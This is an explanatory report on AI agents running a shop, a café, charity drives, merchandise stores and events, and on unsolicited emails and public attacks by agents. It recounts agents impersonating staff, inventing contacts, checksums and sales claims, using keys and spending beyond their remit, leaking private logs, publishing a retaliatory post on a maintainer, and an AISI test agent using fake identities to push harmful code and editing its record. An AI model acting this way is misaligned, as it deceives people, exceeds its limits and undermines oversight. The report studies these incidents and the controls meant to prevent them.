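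It is hard to say how much of this is Luna's fault, because nobody ran a similar shop with a human in charge for comparison. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) attributes the losses to the agent's decisions. But Andon Labs signed the lease before it handed the shop to Luna, and an experienced manager might also have struggled to cover that rent by selling candles and board games.

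### Mona's café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm on 18 April 2026 with another agent, Mona, in charge. Mona runs on Google's Gemini and had a budget of just over $21,000. According to Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?*, the lab told Mona to run the café at a profit, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details itself and ask for any new tools it needed.

Mona did much of the preparation well. It arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers, wrote a menu and hired baristas. The paperwork still took up other people's time. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison (2026), the police sent back a drawing that Mona had submitted for a permit.

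More seriously, Mona posed as an Andon Labs employee when it wrote to the licensing office about the alcohol licence, because it expected officials to answer a person faster. The lab told it to stop, but it did the same thing again under a different employee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Nobody had tricked Mona into this. A more reliable control than telling it to stop would be for the email system to add a fixed sender name and a line identifying Mona as an AI to every message.

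Mona's ordering was poor from the start. In the first week it bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the baristas pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes went off too quickly, it ordered 22.5 kg of tinned ones for sandwiches that needed fresh. It also bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves, nine litres of coconut milk and four first-aid kits. The staff put its stranger purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the Hall of Shame. On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the order deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also sent suppliers emails marked "EMERGENCY".

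*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports an explanation from Hanna Petersson, who works at Andon Labs. A language model can work from only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, and Mona no longer has access to an old order once it drops out of that window. This could well explain the gloves and napkins, if Mona kept reordering things it already had. It doesn't explain the eggs, since that mistake was about the kitchen's equipment. Having the software show Mona a stock list before every order would help with the first problem, much as cost data helped Claudius, and a list of that equipment would help with the second.

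The café took 10,000 kronor, or about $1,068, in its first week, Backlund told Observer. It had 50 to 80 customers a day that week, according to Newsbeast's *Καφετέρια στη Στοκχόλμη λειτουργεί με μάνατζερ την… τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a Greek version of a report by the news agency AFP. These figures imply that customers spent an average of $2 to $3 each, so many probably came just to look. By mid-May sales had passed $5,700, but less than $5,000 of the budget remained. Much of the budget had gone on one-time setup costs.

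Trade then got much worse. On most days the café recorded fewer than ten purchases, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (12 November 2026). On many days the charges for running the model matched or exceeded the takings. Better ordering could not have made those days profitable, because the café could not have made a profit even with free coffee, milk and labour.

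Mona got a better review as a boss than as a buyer. The barista Kajetan Grzelczak said it communicated well and let him add his own items to the menu. He said in Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona* that he preferred working there to the other cafés he had worked in. But he also told AFP that Mona sent messages late at night and did not always handle leave properly. An agent doesn't stop working in the evening, so someone has to set working hours in the messaging software.

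### Seventeen late arrivals in 23 shifts

On 14 August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee at the San Francisco shop. The lab believed it was the first time an AI manager had done this. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had done very little about it until people at the lab intervened.

Luna had already written a rule that covered lateness. It produced a staff handbook six days before hiring the employee, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising The Decoder's report. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Since the employee was punctual only six times, the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift.

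But the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory, as the lab put it. Luna formally logged six of the late arrivals and let the other eleven pass. Once, when the employee was working alone, the shop opened 68 minutes late. Barmann (2026) reports other problems in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*. Luna approved a trip to buy snacks on the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, the employee announced a second trip to the store, and Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

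Eventually someone at the lab told Luna to carry out "a deep memory search" for its guidelines. Luna found the handbook and recommended a formal warning, the next step under its own rules. A lab staff member told it that the employee had already received warnings, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. The lab also asked Luna to consider whether this was the right person for the job. Luna recommended parting ways only after that. Lab staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, and Luna advised that someone tell the employee in a conversation.

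Accounts differ on those earlier warnings. Stan (2026), in *The AI store manager fired its first human*, reports that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months, and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* gives a similar account. Other reports describe Luna as routinely forgiving lateness. Both could be true if Luna had occasionally reprimanded the employee without following the handbook, then lost track of the reprimands. It's otherwise hard to see why Luna would propose a formal warning and need a person to tell it about the previous ones. The difference matters to the employee because Luna's policy called for a written warning before dismissal. A personnel file with a dated copy of each warning would settle the question, which an agent's memory can't reliably do.

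The human review was also less independent than it sounds. Petersson said the lab would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, and that it had seen no need to because the dismissal was warranted. But the lab had already stepped in by asking whether the employee was the right fit, a somewhat leading question, and it then approved the answer. Earlier agents had given way to customers who kept pressing them, so Luna's change of mind may owe more to the prompting than to its judgement. A better reviewer would have taken no part in the conversation and would have heard from the employee first.

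Andon Labs replayed the situation with seven leading models and found that the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones would have hesitated more. If the replays included the lab's prompts, they show that a model can reach a decision once someone has given it the rule and asked it the question. Luna had trouble at an earlier step, noticing the pattern without help.

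A later incident suggests that newer models still have this difficulty. In July (after the dismissal, according to News Anyway), an employee told Luna they would be half an hour late, then stopped replying and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, by then running on Claude Fable 5, replied "no stress, get here safe" and logged the matter as "no issue".

Luna's forgotten warnings, like Vendo's forgotten orders, never reached anyone for review. The lab's automatic monitor could easily have missed them too, because Luna's standing instructions may not have included the handbook it wrote later. The search did find the handbook, so Luna had kept a copy, but nothing reminded it to check the handbook when an employee was late. Ordinary timesheet software could count late arrivals and remind the manager at the third, whichever model was running the shop.

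Petersson thinks a human boss would have dismissed the employee much sooner, and he said the experiment had not shown AI to be more ruthless. But he worries that this could change, because developers increasingly train models to pursue goals. Luna's leniency also caused problems. Customers found the shop closed, and the employee, who could have corrected the problem after three late arrivals, later lost the job. Luna then moved too quickly to find a replacement, recommending a candidate who seemed underqualified and had missed the first interview.

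A colleague of the dismissed employee was not much troubled by any of this and was more concerned that the shop was not making money. He told Pirate Wires (*the first human fired by ai*, 2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called Luna "a damn near non-entity".

### The employer as backstop

Andon Labs legally employs the staff at Andon Market, although Luna wrote in April that it could "technically" fire people. The lab guarantees their pay and handles personnel matters. When Luna cancels a shift, for example, people at the lab arrange the worker's pay, so the company bears the cost of a bad rota and the worker need not lose a day's wages.

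This protection would hold even if Luna missed the next month's payroll and nobody noticed in time, because the lab would still owe the wages. The monitoring software can help only if it detects the problem.

This protection has limits. Fortune (2026) reports that the lab wrote in its launch post that no one's livelihood depended on an AI's judgement alone, and added "For now". Guaranteed pay protects workers from missed wages only while they are employed, and the dismissed worker still lost the job. Whether workers stay employed depends on the quality of the review. An ordinary company might also be less generous. Andon Labs pays people to watch Luna to study the results, whereas a retailer would probably install an AI manager to save on managers.

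The fixed budget is the other backstop. It limits what Luna can spend, but the lab can still lose more. Three years' rent comes to $270,000, so the $100,000 budget would cover just over 13 months of it, and the landlord can pursue the company that signed the lease for the rest. A budget also stops a failing business only if the owner lets the money run out. The café had less than $5,000 left in May and was still trading in November on a handful of sales a day, so Andon Labs presumably put in more money or paid some of the bills itself.

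Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, asked who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. These two businesses at least have a company to hold responsible, and its employees know how the agent works.

All this fits poorly with the lab's Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, which says "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage" and describes the lab's aim as autonomous organisations without them. The dismissal partly supports this claim, since the people in the loop had steered the decision they then reviewed. But the staff's main protections still came from an employer with human managers, and the lab has not yet shown what would replace them.

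### Publicity and public testing

Barmann calls Andon Market a store with no clear purpose beyond marketing the start-up behind it, and admits that he is helping by writing about it. The criticism is reasonable, since Andon Labs works with the largest AI developers and front-page coverage of its shop can help it find more work. Backlund has also said that he wants people to see how capable the agents are, and that a focus on failures hides this.

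The founders say they don't want to build a chain of AI-run shops. They argue that such businesses are coming anyway, and that it is better for the first ones to belong to people who monitor every interaction and measure how much autonomy an agent can handle. They have published embarrassing material, including the forgotten handbook and the false names in the licence application, but this doesn't settle their motives because such stories also attract reporters.

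The results would be more useful if outsiders could check them. Shortly after the opening, a commenter on the forum Hacker News asked for logs that separated Luna's decisions from those of humans. Luna replied in a blog post with a few examples and said it was responsible for the outcomes. The lab later published a detailed account of the dismissal with quotations from the conversations, which is how readers know about the prompting. A complete record of one ordinary week, including every message from the lab, would better show how much of the shop Luna runs.

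Publicity also makes the businesses look healthier than they are. Luna acknowledged that curiosity brought in some of its early customers and would not sustain a three-year lease. Andon Market appeared on the front page of The New York Times in its first month, according to its website, but its monthly revenue still barely covered the rent. Customers largely stopped coming to the Stockholm café.

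Willison objects to the experiments on ethical grounds. The staff know that an AI manages them and have a contract with the lab, but the licensing officials, the police who checked the drawing and the suppliers who received "EMERGENCY" emails never agreed to take part in a test. Andon Labs could spare them much of the trouble by having a person read official applications and large orders before Mona sends them, as it did with Claudius's emails. The trial would then be less autonomous, but the lab would still learn what Mona had intended to send.

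## Agents that raised money, sold merchandise and organised events

Unlike Luna and Mona, the agents in the AI Village usually had neither a business nor the money to run one, so they depended on strangers to donate, buy or attend events. AI Digest, a project that explains AI capabilities to the public, started the Village on 2 April 2025. AI Digest gives several language models a computer each, email and a shared chat, and sets them a goal to pursue for days or weeks while anyone can watch online.

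The idea for the project came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who proposed letting 100 agents each pursue a goal of its own in public, according to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*. AI Digest began with four agents working about two hours a day. By the time Kozobarich described the project in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, it had 27 agents working eight hours a day.

Each session starts with a prompt containing the agent's identity, tools and goal, recent chat messages from the other agents, and a memory file that the agent wrote itself. The agent takes one action at a time, such as a click or a message, and after 40 actions it selects what to keep and adds it to the file. When the file grows too long, the agent condenses it. Kozobarich points out that conclusions are more likely to be kept through this process than the doubts that went with them, and that other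 agents can pick up a mistake and record it too.

The agents use ordinary web pages with a mouse pointer. A member of the team explained in a comment on *Season recap of the village* that this was partly because viewers find it easy to follow. Some of the failures below come from that choice, since software that connects directly to a shop's systems cannot click the wrong button.

### Two charities and 240 hours of work

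The agents' first goal was to choose a charity together and raise as much money as they could. The team started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o, and AI Digest replaced all but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with newer models during the fundraiser. The agents raised $1,984, of which $1,481 went to Helen Keller International and $503 to the Malaria Consortium. Four agents working two hours a day for 30 days put in 240 hours, so they raised about $8.27 an hour, before subtracting the cost of the models and the staff's time.

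Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up a donation page on JustGiving, ran a Twitter account and sent out a press release. o1 tried to build a good reputation on Reddit before posting an appeal, but Reddit suspended its account for being a bot. According to AI Digest, several agents kept typing the subject of an email into the recipient field. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a complete email thanking the donors, then made up an address to send it to, and a person had to point out that the address did not exist.

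Anyone watching could write to the agents in the chat. Some visitors corrected mistakes, while others asked for a game of Wordle, a four-day itinerary for Warsaw or an OnlyFans page. AI Digest introduced chat moderation earlier than it had planned. Its staff also urged the agents to stop writing planning documents and do something else. GPT-4.1 produced false reports of what the other agents had done and was so unhelpful that staff told it to go to sleep.

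The viewers were also the main source of donations (Tekofsky, 2026, *More capable AI, less money raised*), so the $8.27 an hour depends partly on how much they enjoyed watching.

### Resonance

AI Digest let the agents pick their second goal, and they chose to write a story. When staff hinted that this was a little unambitious, the agents added an idea from Twitter, which was to gather 100 people. The story, *Resonance*, was science fiction in which the audience votes on what happens next.

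The agents struggled to find a venue. o3 invented a budget, and the agents sent only eight emails to venues in 26 days, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*. One venue wanted $7,500. A free room at the Oakland public library closed at 5:30 pm on Saturdays, but the agents had planned to start at seven. Staff eventually told them to give up and pick a park, and o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco.

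o3 also invented a mailing list of 93 people. It told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet responded by creating an empty file with "93" in its name. All four agents then searched for the missing contacts for four days, although several people told them that the list had never existed. o3 even reported checksums, codes calculated from a file's contents, for files that weren't there, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025). Adam, a member of AI Digest's staff, had to tell the agents that the sign-ups they thought they had lost were imaginary. He thought one agent had made them up and the rest had copied the claim into their memories.

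Kozobarich describes a hunt for an imaginary document, possibly the same one, in which the agents took people's corrections as gaslighting. An agent later wrote a history of the Village in which it praised the agents for trusting their own experience over official pronouncements. A correction in the chat may not last if the false claim is still in the memory file that the agent reads at its next session, so staff need to check that file as well.

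The agents had no host until the day before the event. Larissa Schiavo saw their request on Twitter and offered to help. She worked with Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Schiavo writes in *PRIMARY HOPE* that she brought a laptop and a satellite internet connection to the park, used her earphones as a microphone, read the story aloud and counted the votes. AI Digest supplied someone to film the event. At one point the story stopped making sense, and the agents edited the slides while the audience waited.

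AI Digest counted 23 people at the event on 18 June 2025. Schiavo remembers 20-odd people, most of whom she knew, including her fiancé and one of her bosses. One person had flown in from Texas.

### Four merchandise shops

For the third goal, which began on 26 June 2025, Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each had to open an online shop and compete to make the largest profit. They sold through Printful, which prints each shirt only after someone orders it, so they did not have to buy stock. They needed a person's identity to open accounts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* that Adam gave them his details for these checks. According to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, viewers solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, for the two Claude models.

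On the second day, viewers filled the chat with invented market news, such as a 225% rise in squirrel merchandise and a presidential subsidy for Japanese bears. Gemini abandoned its planned design and drew a bear. Early in the contest, AI Digest closed the chat to visitors to see how the agents would manage without advice.

Adam checked the Printful accounts at the end. The table compares his figures, from AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025), with the number of orders each agent thought it had.

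| Agent | Revenue | Profit | Actual orders | Agent's own count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | $564 | $126 | 24 | About 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $198 | $68 | 8 | 8 |
| o3 | $111 | $39 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $106 | $22 | 4 | 0 |

Three of the four agents were wrong about their results. Two of those had done better than they said, so boasting can't explain their errors. Adam suspected that Opus had misread its page and that o3 and Gemini had not checked theirs recently.

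Opus's advertising is harder to excuse. It published more than 25 articles promoting its shop, one of which announced nine orders in an hour and a "mystery discount", which Opus put at 38.5%. o3 went through Opus's checkout, found no such discount and published an article saying so. Customers would not normally have a competitor checking such a claim for them.

Kozobarich found a worse case when the agents later worked on reducing global poverty. They built a web page for checking who qualified for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International politely declined, probably with an automatic reply. The agents recorded the reply as a sign that their tool was useful, and by the end of the campaign they were telling other organisations that Heifer used it to check more than 100 million people.

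The sales figures also don't show how customers fared. Most of the T-shirts came in only one size, because the agents had not noticed that they had to select each size separately. One person bought an extra-small shirt they could not wear. When Opus tried to fix its listing, the shirt became available only in 5XL.

AI Digest's written history of the contest was unreliable. A language model summarises each goal, and AI Digest warns readers that the summaries may contain errors. In the summary of this contest, Gemini never managed to list a product, when in fact it made four sales. Gemini blamed its troubles on software bugs, but human editors added notes explaining that most were its own misclicks. Anyone who wanted to know what the shops did would have to check their Printful accounts.

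### A showcase with a $1,000 budget

A year after the park reading, AI Digest asked for another event and provided much more help. On 8 June 2026 it gave the job to Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 (AI Digest, *Organise an event!*, 2026). They could choose any event that people could attend at a venue in San Francisco. This time Schiavo had an official role. The agents had a week of her time, and she could spend up to $1,000 at their request. She could also object to their plans or suggest alternatives.

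The agents settled on an evening of demonstrations and games. Schiavo offered them two venues on the first day. They chose the smaller one, The Fold, and she signed the rental agreement. Opus 4.8 noticed that the agents had the wrong street in the address before the address went on the flyers. Claude Fable 5 joined on the second day and reviewed all the materials in the role of a shy guest who would not ask for help. It found a sign with outdated times and an activity that left guests stuck if something failed. Schiavo did the shopping, got the printing done at FedEx when her printer broke, and tested the projector, microphones and Wi-Fi in the room.

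More than 70 people had said they would come, many of them after AI Digest mentioned the event in its newsletter, but 15 attended on the evening of 13 June. AI Digest does not give the final bill; if Schiavo spent the whole $1,000, the event cost about $67 a guest.

Hours earlier, Anthropic had suspended access to Fable 5 because of a US government export control directive, so one of the main builders was missing. The other agents could still use the web pages it had made, but they struggled to keep up with a live audience. When Schiavo gave Opus 4.8 its cue to welcome the guests, it was busy condensing its memory and took 69 seconds to reply. Kimi missed its turn twice. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, the agents identified it as a utility knife, a piece of cloth or strap, and a blank white rectangle.

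A smaller incident matters more for oversight. Guests could post messages to a page projected in the room, and two spam messages appeared on it before the doors opened. Gemini 3.5 Flash was responsible for removing spam but was paused. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was working on a different goal in another chat room, read about the problem, took the moderation key from a configuration file and hid the messages. This helped, but it means that an agent outside the team could use the team's key because it could read the file. The agent could also have used Schiavo's card number if it had been in a similar file.

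### What better models changed

The agents took about a month to get *Resonance* to the park and six days to organise the showcase. In 2025 they had trouble sharing a working link to the sign-up form until viewers taught them to paste it instead of typing it from memory. In 2026 they built web pages that guests could use on their phones, and they found many of their own mistakes before anyone else did. AI Digest's account of the showcase includes nothing like the list of 93 contacts.

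Part of the improvement came from better conditions, though. The 2026 team had money, an experienced organiser from the first day, and web hosting and a domain name from AI Digest's staff. *Resonance* might also have gone faster if someone had offered the agents two suitable venues on the first afternoon.

By contrast, the fundraiser raised less when AI Digest repeated it in April 2026 with newer models, this time for Doctors Without Borders. The agents raised $510 from 17 donors, about a quarter of the first year's total. They built a 29-page website, two videos and two games, according to AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026). Tekofsky thinks the total fell mainly because fewer people were excited to follow along. Visitors could no longer write in the chat, and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty.

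The agents also spent much of their effort on other AIs, which had no money but were the audience for most of their promotion. On ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Rules against contacting strangers made it harder for the agents to reach people.

The new models still needed people for some of the same tasks. In 2025 o3 could not finish an invitation because the site required a code sent to a phone, and in 2026 a person had to confirm Gemini's account on Moltbook, a social network for agents. In the park, the agents tried one delivery site after another to order a pizza without a credit card, and a year later Schiavo made their purchases. She also signed the venue contract and carried the supplies there.

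A more capable model could probably handle some of this if someone gave it a phone number and a payment card. But websites and venues ask for identification and signatures partly so that they can hold a person or company responsible, and a more capable model would not meet that need. It also could not do physical tasks such as carrying a projector.

### Counting the human help

Attendance fell from 23 to 15 between the two events, and donations fell from $1,984 to $510 between the two fundraisers. These figures depend on the helpers, the publicity and how curious people were, as well as on the agents' work. Those other factors also changed, so the declines alone don't show that the agents got worse.

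While the agents in the park were failing to order a pizza, a man from a nearby running group offered the audience some spare ones. Someone watching from a distance could have concluded that the agents had ordered them. Attendance could be misread in a similar way. Much of the audience came because they were friends of Schiavo or already followed AI Digest, so a headcount overstates how many people the agents attracted.

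The agents' own accounts can hide this help. In *How 12 AI Agents Collaborated to Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders*, a post about the 2026 campaign, gemini-3-1-pro described the agents as "collaborating entirely on our own". Yet a supporter known as Minuteandone reported broken links and told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which GPT-5.4 had assumed was impossible. The same supporter objected that a page generating thank-you letters felt like lying, because the agents had not written the letters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) was more careful in its appeal to donors, stating that it was an AI and that AI Digest ran the project.

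A fairer measure would list every human contribution, with who made it, whether the agents asked for it, and whether the work would have stopped without it. For *Resonance*, staff ended the venue search without being asked, after weeks of failure, which counts against the agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found its own host by publicly asking for one, which counts in its favour, since human organisers recruit helpers too. Hours of help would be a poor measure on their own, because a viewer's tip about pasting links took a few seconds to give, but people could not have signed up without it.

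Even a complete list would not show how many people would have come if a human had organised the same event. To find out, someone would have to run both events and advertise them in the same way. Tekofsky compares the Village to anthropology and does not claim it can separate causes neatly.

### When AI Digest added each safeguard

AI Digest introduced its controls gradually, and some, such as closing the chat, were as much for the experiment as for safety. The dates below are when each measure began or, where that is unclear, a date when it was already in use.

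| When | Measure | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Chat moderation | Visitors who distracted the agents |
| Late June or early July 2025 | Agent-only chat, reopened on 16 July and closed again by April 2026 | Advice and false information from visitors |
| July 2025 | A staff check of the shops' accounts | False sales figures |
| By April 2026 | Rules against contacting strangers | Unwanted messages |
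| By 14 April 2026 | A tool for requesting approval of unsolicited outreach | Unwanted messages |
| By June 2026 | Automatic reminders | Agents that stopped working |
| 8 June 2026 | A human buyer with a $1,000 budget | Spending and unrealistic plans |

For the first year, the agents were kept from overspending mainly by having almost no money. Their messages needed more control. Before the approval tool was introduced, they had already sent emails that nobody asked for, including one to the programmer Rob Pike. On 14 April a bug in the tool lost every request, and Tekofsky fixed it the next day. AI Digest also lists slow approvals among the campaign's difficulties.

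An agent will ask for approval only if it recognises that a message is unsolicited. A tool like this therefore does little to stop an agent that thinks a stranger will be pleased to hear from it, unless the email system also blocks messages to new addresses.

### A networking evening in Manchester

Agents have also organised events outside research projects. A free evening for people interested in AI was scheduled for 1 April 2026 at one of its sponsors, a Motel One hotel in Manchester. The event's website, OpenClaw Manchester (2026), advertised it as "organised and co-ordinated entirely by Gaskell", an agent built with the software OpenClaw. The programme had five human speakers, a raffle and a session in which guests could question Gaskell.

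"Entirely" was an exaggeration. Three people oversaw Gaskell and the six other agents on its team, according to Semafor's *How I jailbroke an AI agent*. Khubair Nazir, a 19-year-old student at Manchester Metropolitan University, was behind the project.

Gaskell emailed Semafor's reporter to offer an exclusive story, and admitted when asked that it had made other journalists the same offer. It refused to name them, saying that media lists were confidential. The reporter then asked for the raw logs of its actions, and Gaskell sent them, including the journalists' names and some of their emails. Nazir told Semafor that the agents do not know the difference between a public and a private conversation. The logs would have been safer if Gaskell had been unable to read them, or at least to send them.

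The logs also show that another agent, in Manchester, lost its email access after placing a £1,426 catering order without approval. The order still went out, so the approval requirement was probably just an instruction to the agent. A bank card limit might not have stopped the order either, because a caterer can take an order by email and send the bill later. By contrast, a reviewer at Andon Labs read Claudius's email to MIT before it was sent.

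## Messages and public posts that nobody asked for

An email to a stranger takes up the recipient's time even when no money is involved. A public post can damage the reputation of the person it describes. Either can also embarrass the principal or a company that had nothing to do with it.

### A thank-you email to Rob Pike

For Christmas Day 2025, AI Digest gave the agents in the AI Village the goal "Do random acts of kindness". One of them, running on Claude Opus 4.5, began thanking famous programmers. It wrote to Anders Hejlsberg, then Guido van Rossum, then Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go and the text encoding UTF-8. Willison (2025) reconstructed these events in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, using the logs behind AI Digest's public replay page.

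Pike had not given the agent his email address. The agent found it in the record of a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Within about six minutes of logging the address, it had sent him six paragraphs of praise. It then checked that its sent folder had grown from 58 messages to 59. Every check in the log was about whether the email had gone out, not whether Pike would want it.

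Pike wrote on the social network Bluesky that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. He objected to the money and equipment that AI consumes, and to a machine thanking him for striving for simpler software. Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, got a similar email signed by Claude Haiku 4.5. He mocked it in *Thanks AI!* for expressing "an emotion unfelt". People value a thank-you note largely because somebody took the trouble to write it, so better writing would not have made these emails welcome.

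It's FOSS's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious* quotes AI Digest's own summary, which mentions complaints from van Rossum and another programmer, Dan Abramov, as well as hundreds of unsolicited emails. The number of emails is uncertain because a language model writes AI Digest's summaries.

AI Digest could have stopped the email to Pike, and it had already had a warning. In November it had described how four Claude agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or possibly lies, but few strangers can have received them because the agents had invented most of the addresses. The agent that wrote to Pike was capable enough to find a real address, which removed that accidental protection.

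Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the Village, replied to Willison that the agents had not emailed many people until recently. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, but conceded that AI Digest should probably have acted when the agents first wrote to charities. AI Digest added an instruction to the agents' prompt telling them not to send unsolicited email. Willison at first considered this a poor substitute for switching off their email accounts. He then realised that an agent with a web browser could open a free account elsewhere, so it would need the instruction even if its original account were switched off.

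The email gave the Village's web address, so Pike could find out who was responsible. But it was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw comments blaming Anthropic, which had not run the experiment. The new rule may have spared other people, but it came too late for Pike. The logs Willison used to investigate also contained Pike's email address, which Willison removed before quoting them.

### A blog post about Scott Shambaugh

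Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. He reviews the changes that others propose and decides which to accept. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make the software faster. Shambaugh declined it because the project requires every contribution to have a person behind it who understands the code. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken him to do it.

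The agent looked up Shambaugh's past work and published a post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent also presented made-up details as fact. The agent then described its campaign in *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). Under the heading "Counterattack", it listed steps that included linking to the post from the declined proposal and making the post "a permanent public record". Its main complaint was that its change cut running time by 36%, while matplotlib had accepted one from Shambaugh that cut it by 25%. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth accepting from anyone.

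The agent needed no new permission for any of this. Its operator had told it to keep a blog and post often, and the tool it used to submit code could also publish pages and leave comments.

The operator later came forward anonymously, in a statement that Shambaugh quotes. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software. When it reported that someone had commented on its work, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, although one sentence of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing. The file that defined the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the lines "Don't stand down", "Call things out" and "Don't be an asshole". The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines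 had appeared.

Nobody can verify the statement. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. His best evidence is a record showing that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack came eight hours in. A person is unlikely to have typed all that, but the operator could have sent the agent an instruction at any point. 404 Media was more sceptical, and wrote that it was impossible to tell from the information then available whether an agent had acted on its own.

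If the operator's account is true, they could have prevented the post by asking to see drafts. They could also have taken the post down afterwards, but they left the agent running for six more days and told it only, "you should act more professional". In a comment that Shambaugh reproduces, the agent asked what an operator can do to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. This operator could have cancelled its GitHub login or switched off the machine.

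Shambaugh could not find this person, so he published an appeal for the agent's owner to contact him. He got a much better response from the news site Ars Technica, which had covered the story and attributed quotations to him that he had never written. Ars Technica withdrew the article and published a statement admitting that AI had invented the quotations, and the reporter apologised. Readers knew whom to complain to, and they left more than 1,300 comments under the statement.

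The agent also apologised on GitHub and in a post that DeepakNess quotes, where it promised to read projects' policies before contributing. But its post attacking Shambaugh stayed online, so someone searching for his name could find the accusation without the apology. Deleting that post would have removed part of the record. Shambaugh had asked the operator to shut the agent down, and then asked GitHub to preserve its account as evidence. A correction at the top of the original post would have warned new readers and kept the record.

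About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post. This is his rough impression, and he had a stake in the dispute, but it fits his explanation that few people will check every claim in a well-told complaint. His reply probably brought the accusations to many more people than the agent could have reached, but those people also read his answer. He spent hours writing it on the day of the attack, and he already knew how such agents worked. Someone who didn't might have thought an obsessive stranger had written the post and feared for their own safety.

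### False identities in a security test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a more deliberate deception in August 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, one of the agents it had given a cybersecurity challenge tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. The agent made up several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

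AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, most of them connected with this one attempt. It had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' safety filters and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Some tasks were also misconfigured, so they seemed impossible to solve within the rules. AISI therefore warns against assuming that the same behaviour is likely elsewhere. It also isn't sure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

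AISI could have prevented the messages by restricting internet access or watching the tests live. It learned of them only when a general security alarm went off on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. It then stopped the tests within an hour. Until then, the outcome depended on the maintainer, who could not have traced the invented people to a government institute.

AISI acted much more responsibly than Rathbun's operator once it learned what the agent had done. It worked with GitHub to remove the material the agent had left there and to notify the users the agent had dealt with. Removal made sense because the material could have harmed anyone who used it. But when someone challenged the agent in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A person should therefore save a copy before anything is removed, and the agent should not be able to edit or delete the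 record of its own activity. AISI found no evidence that this caused real-world harm, though the maintainer still had to spend time on a dispute with fictitious people.

### What 500 emails cost, and whom

Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, reports a sharp rise in promotional emails that seem to come from a single instruction to an AI to find 500 people, write each a customised message and send it. He finds them worse than ordinary mass mailings because they go to dishonest lengths to connect the product with the recipient. The customised opening probably also wastes more of the reader's time, since an obvious advertisement can be dismissed at a glance.

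Suppose each of the 500 emails costs two cents in computing, so the sender pays $10. If each recipient spends a minute on the email, that adds up to more than eight hours, worth about $250 at $30 an hour. If one recipient in a hundred buys something and each sale earns the sender $20, the sender takes in $100 and makes a $90 profit. It therefore has good reason to do the same next week, even though it has used up $250 of other people's time.

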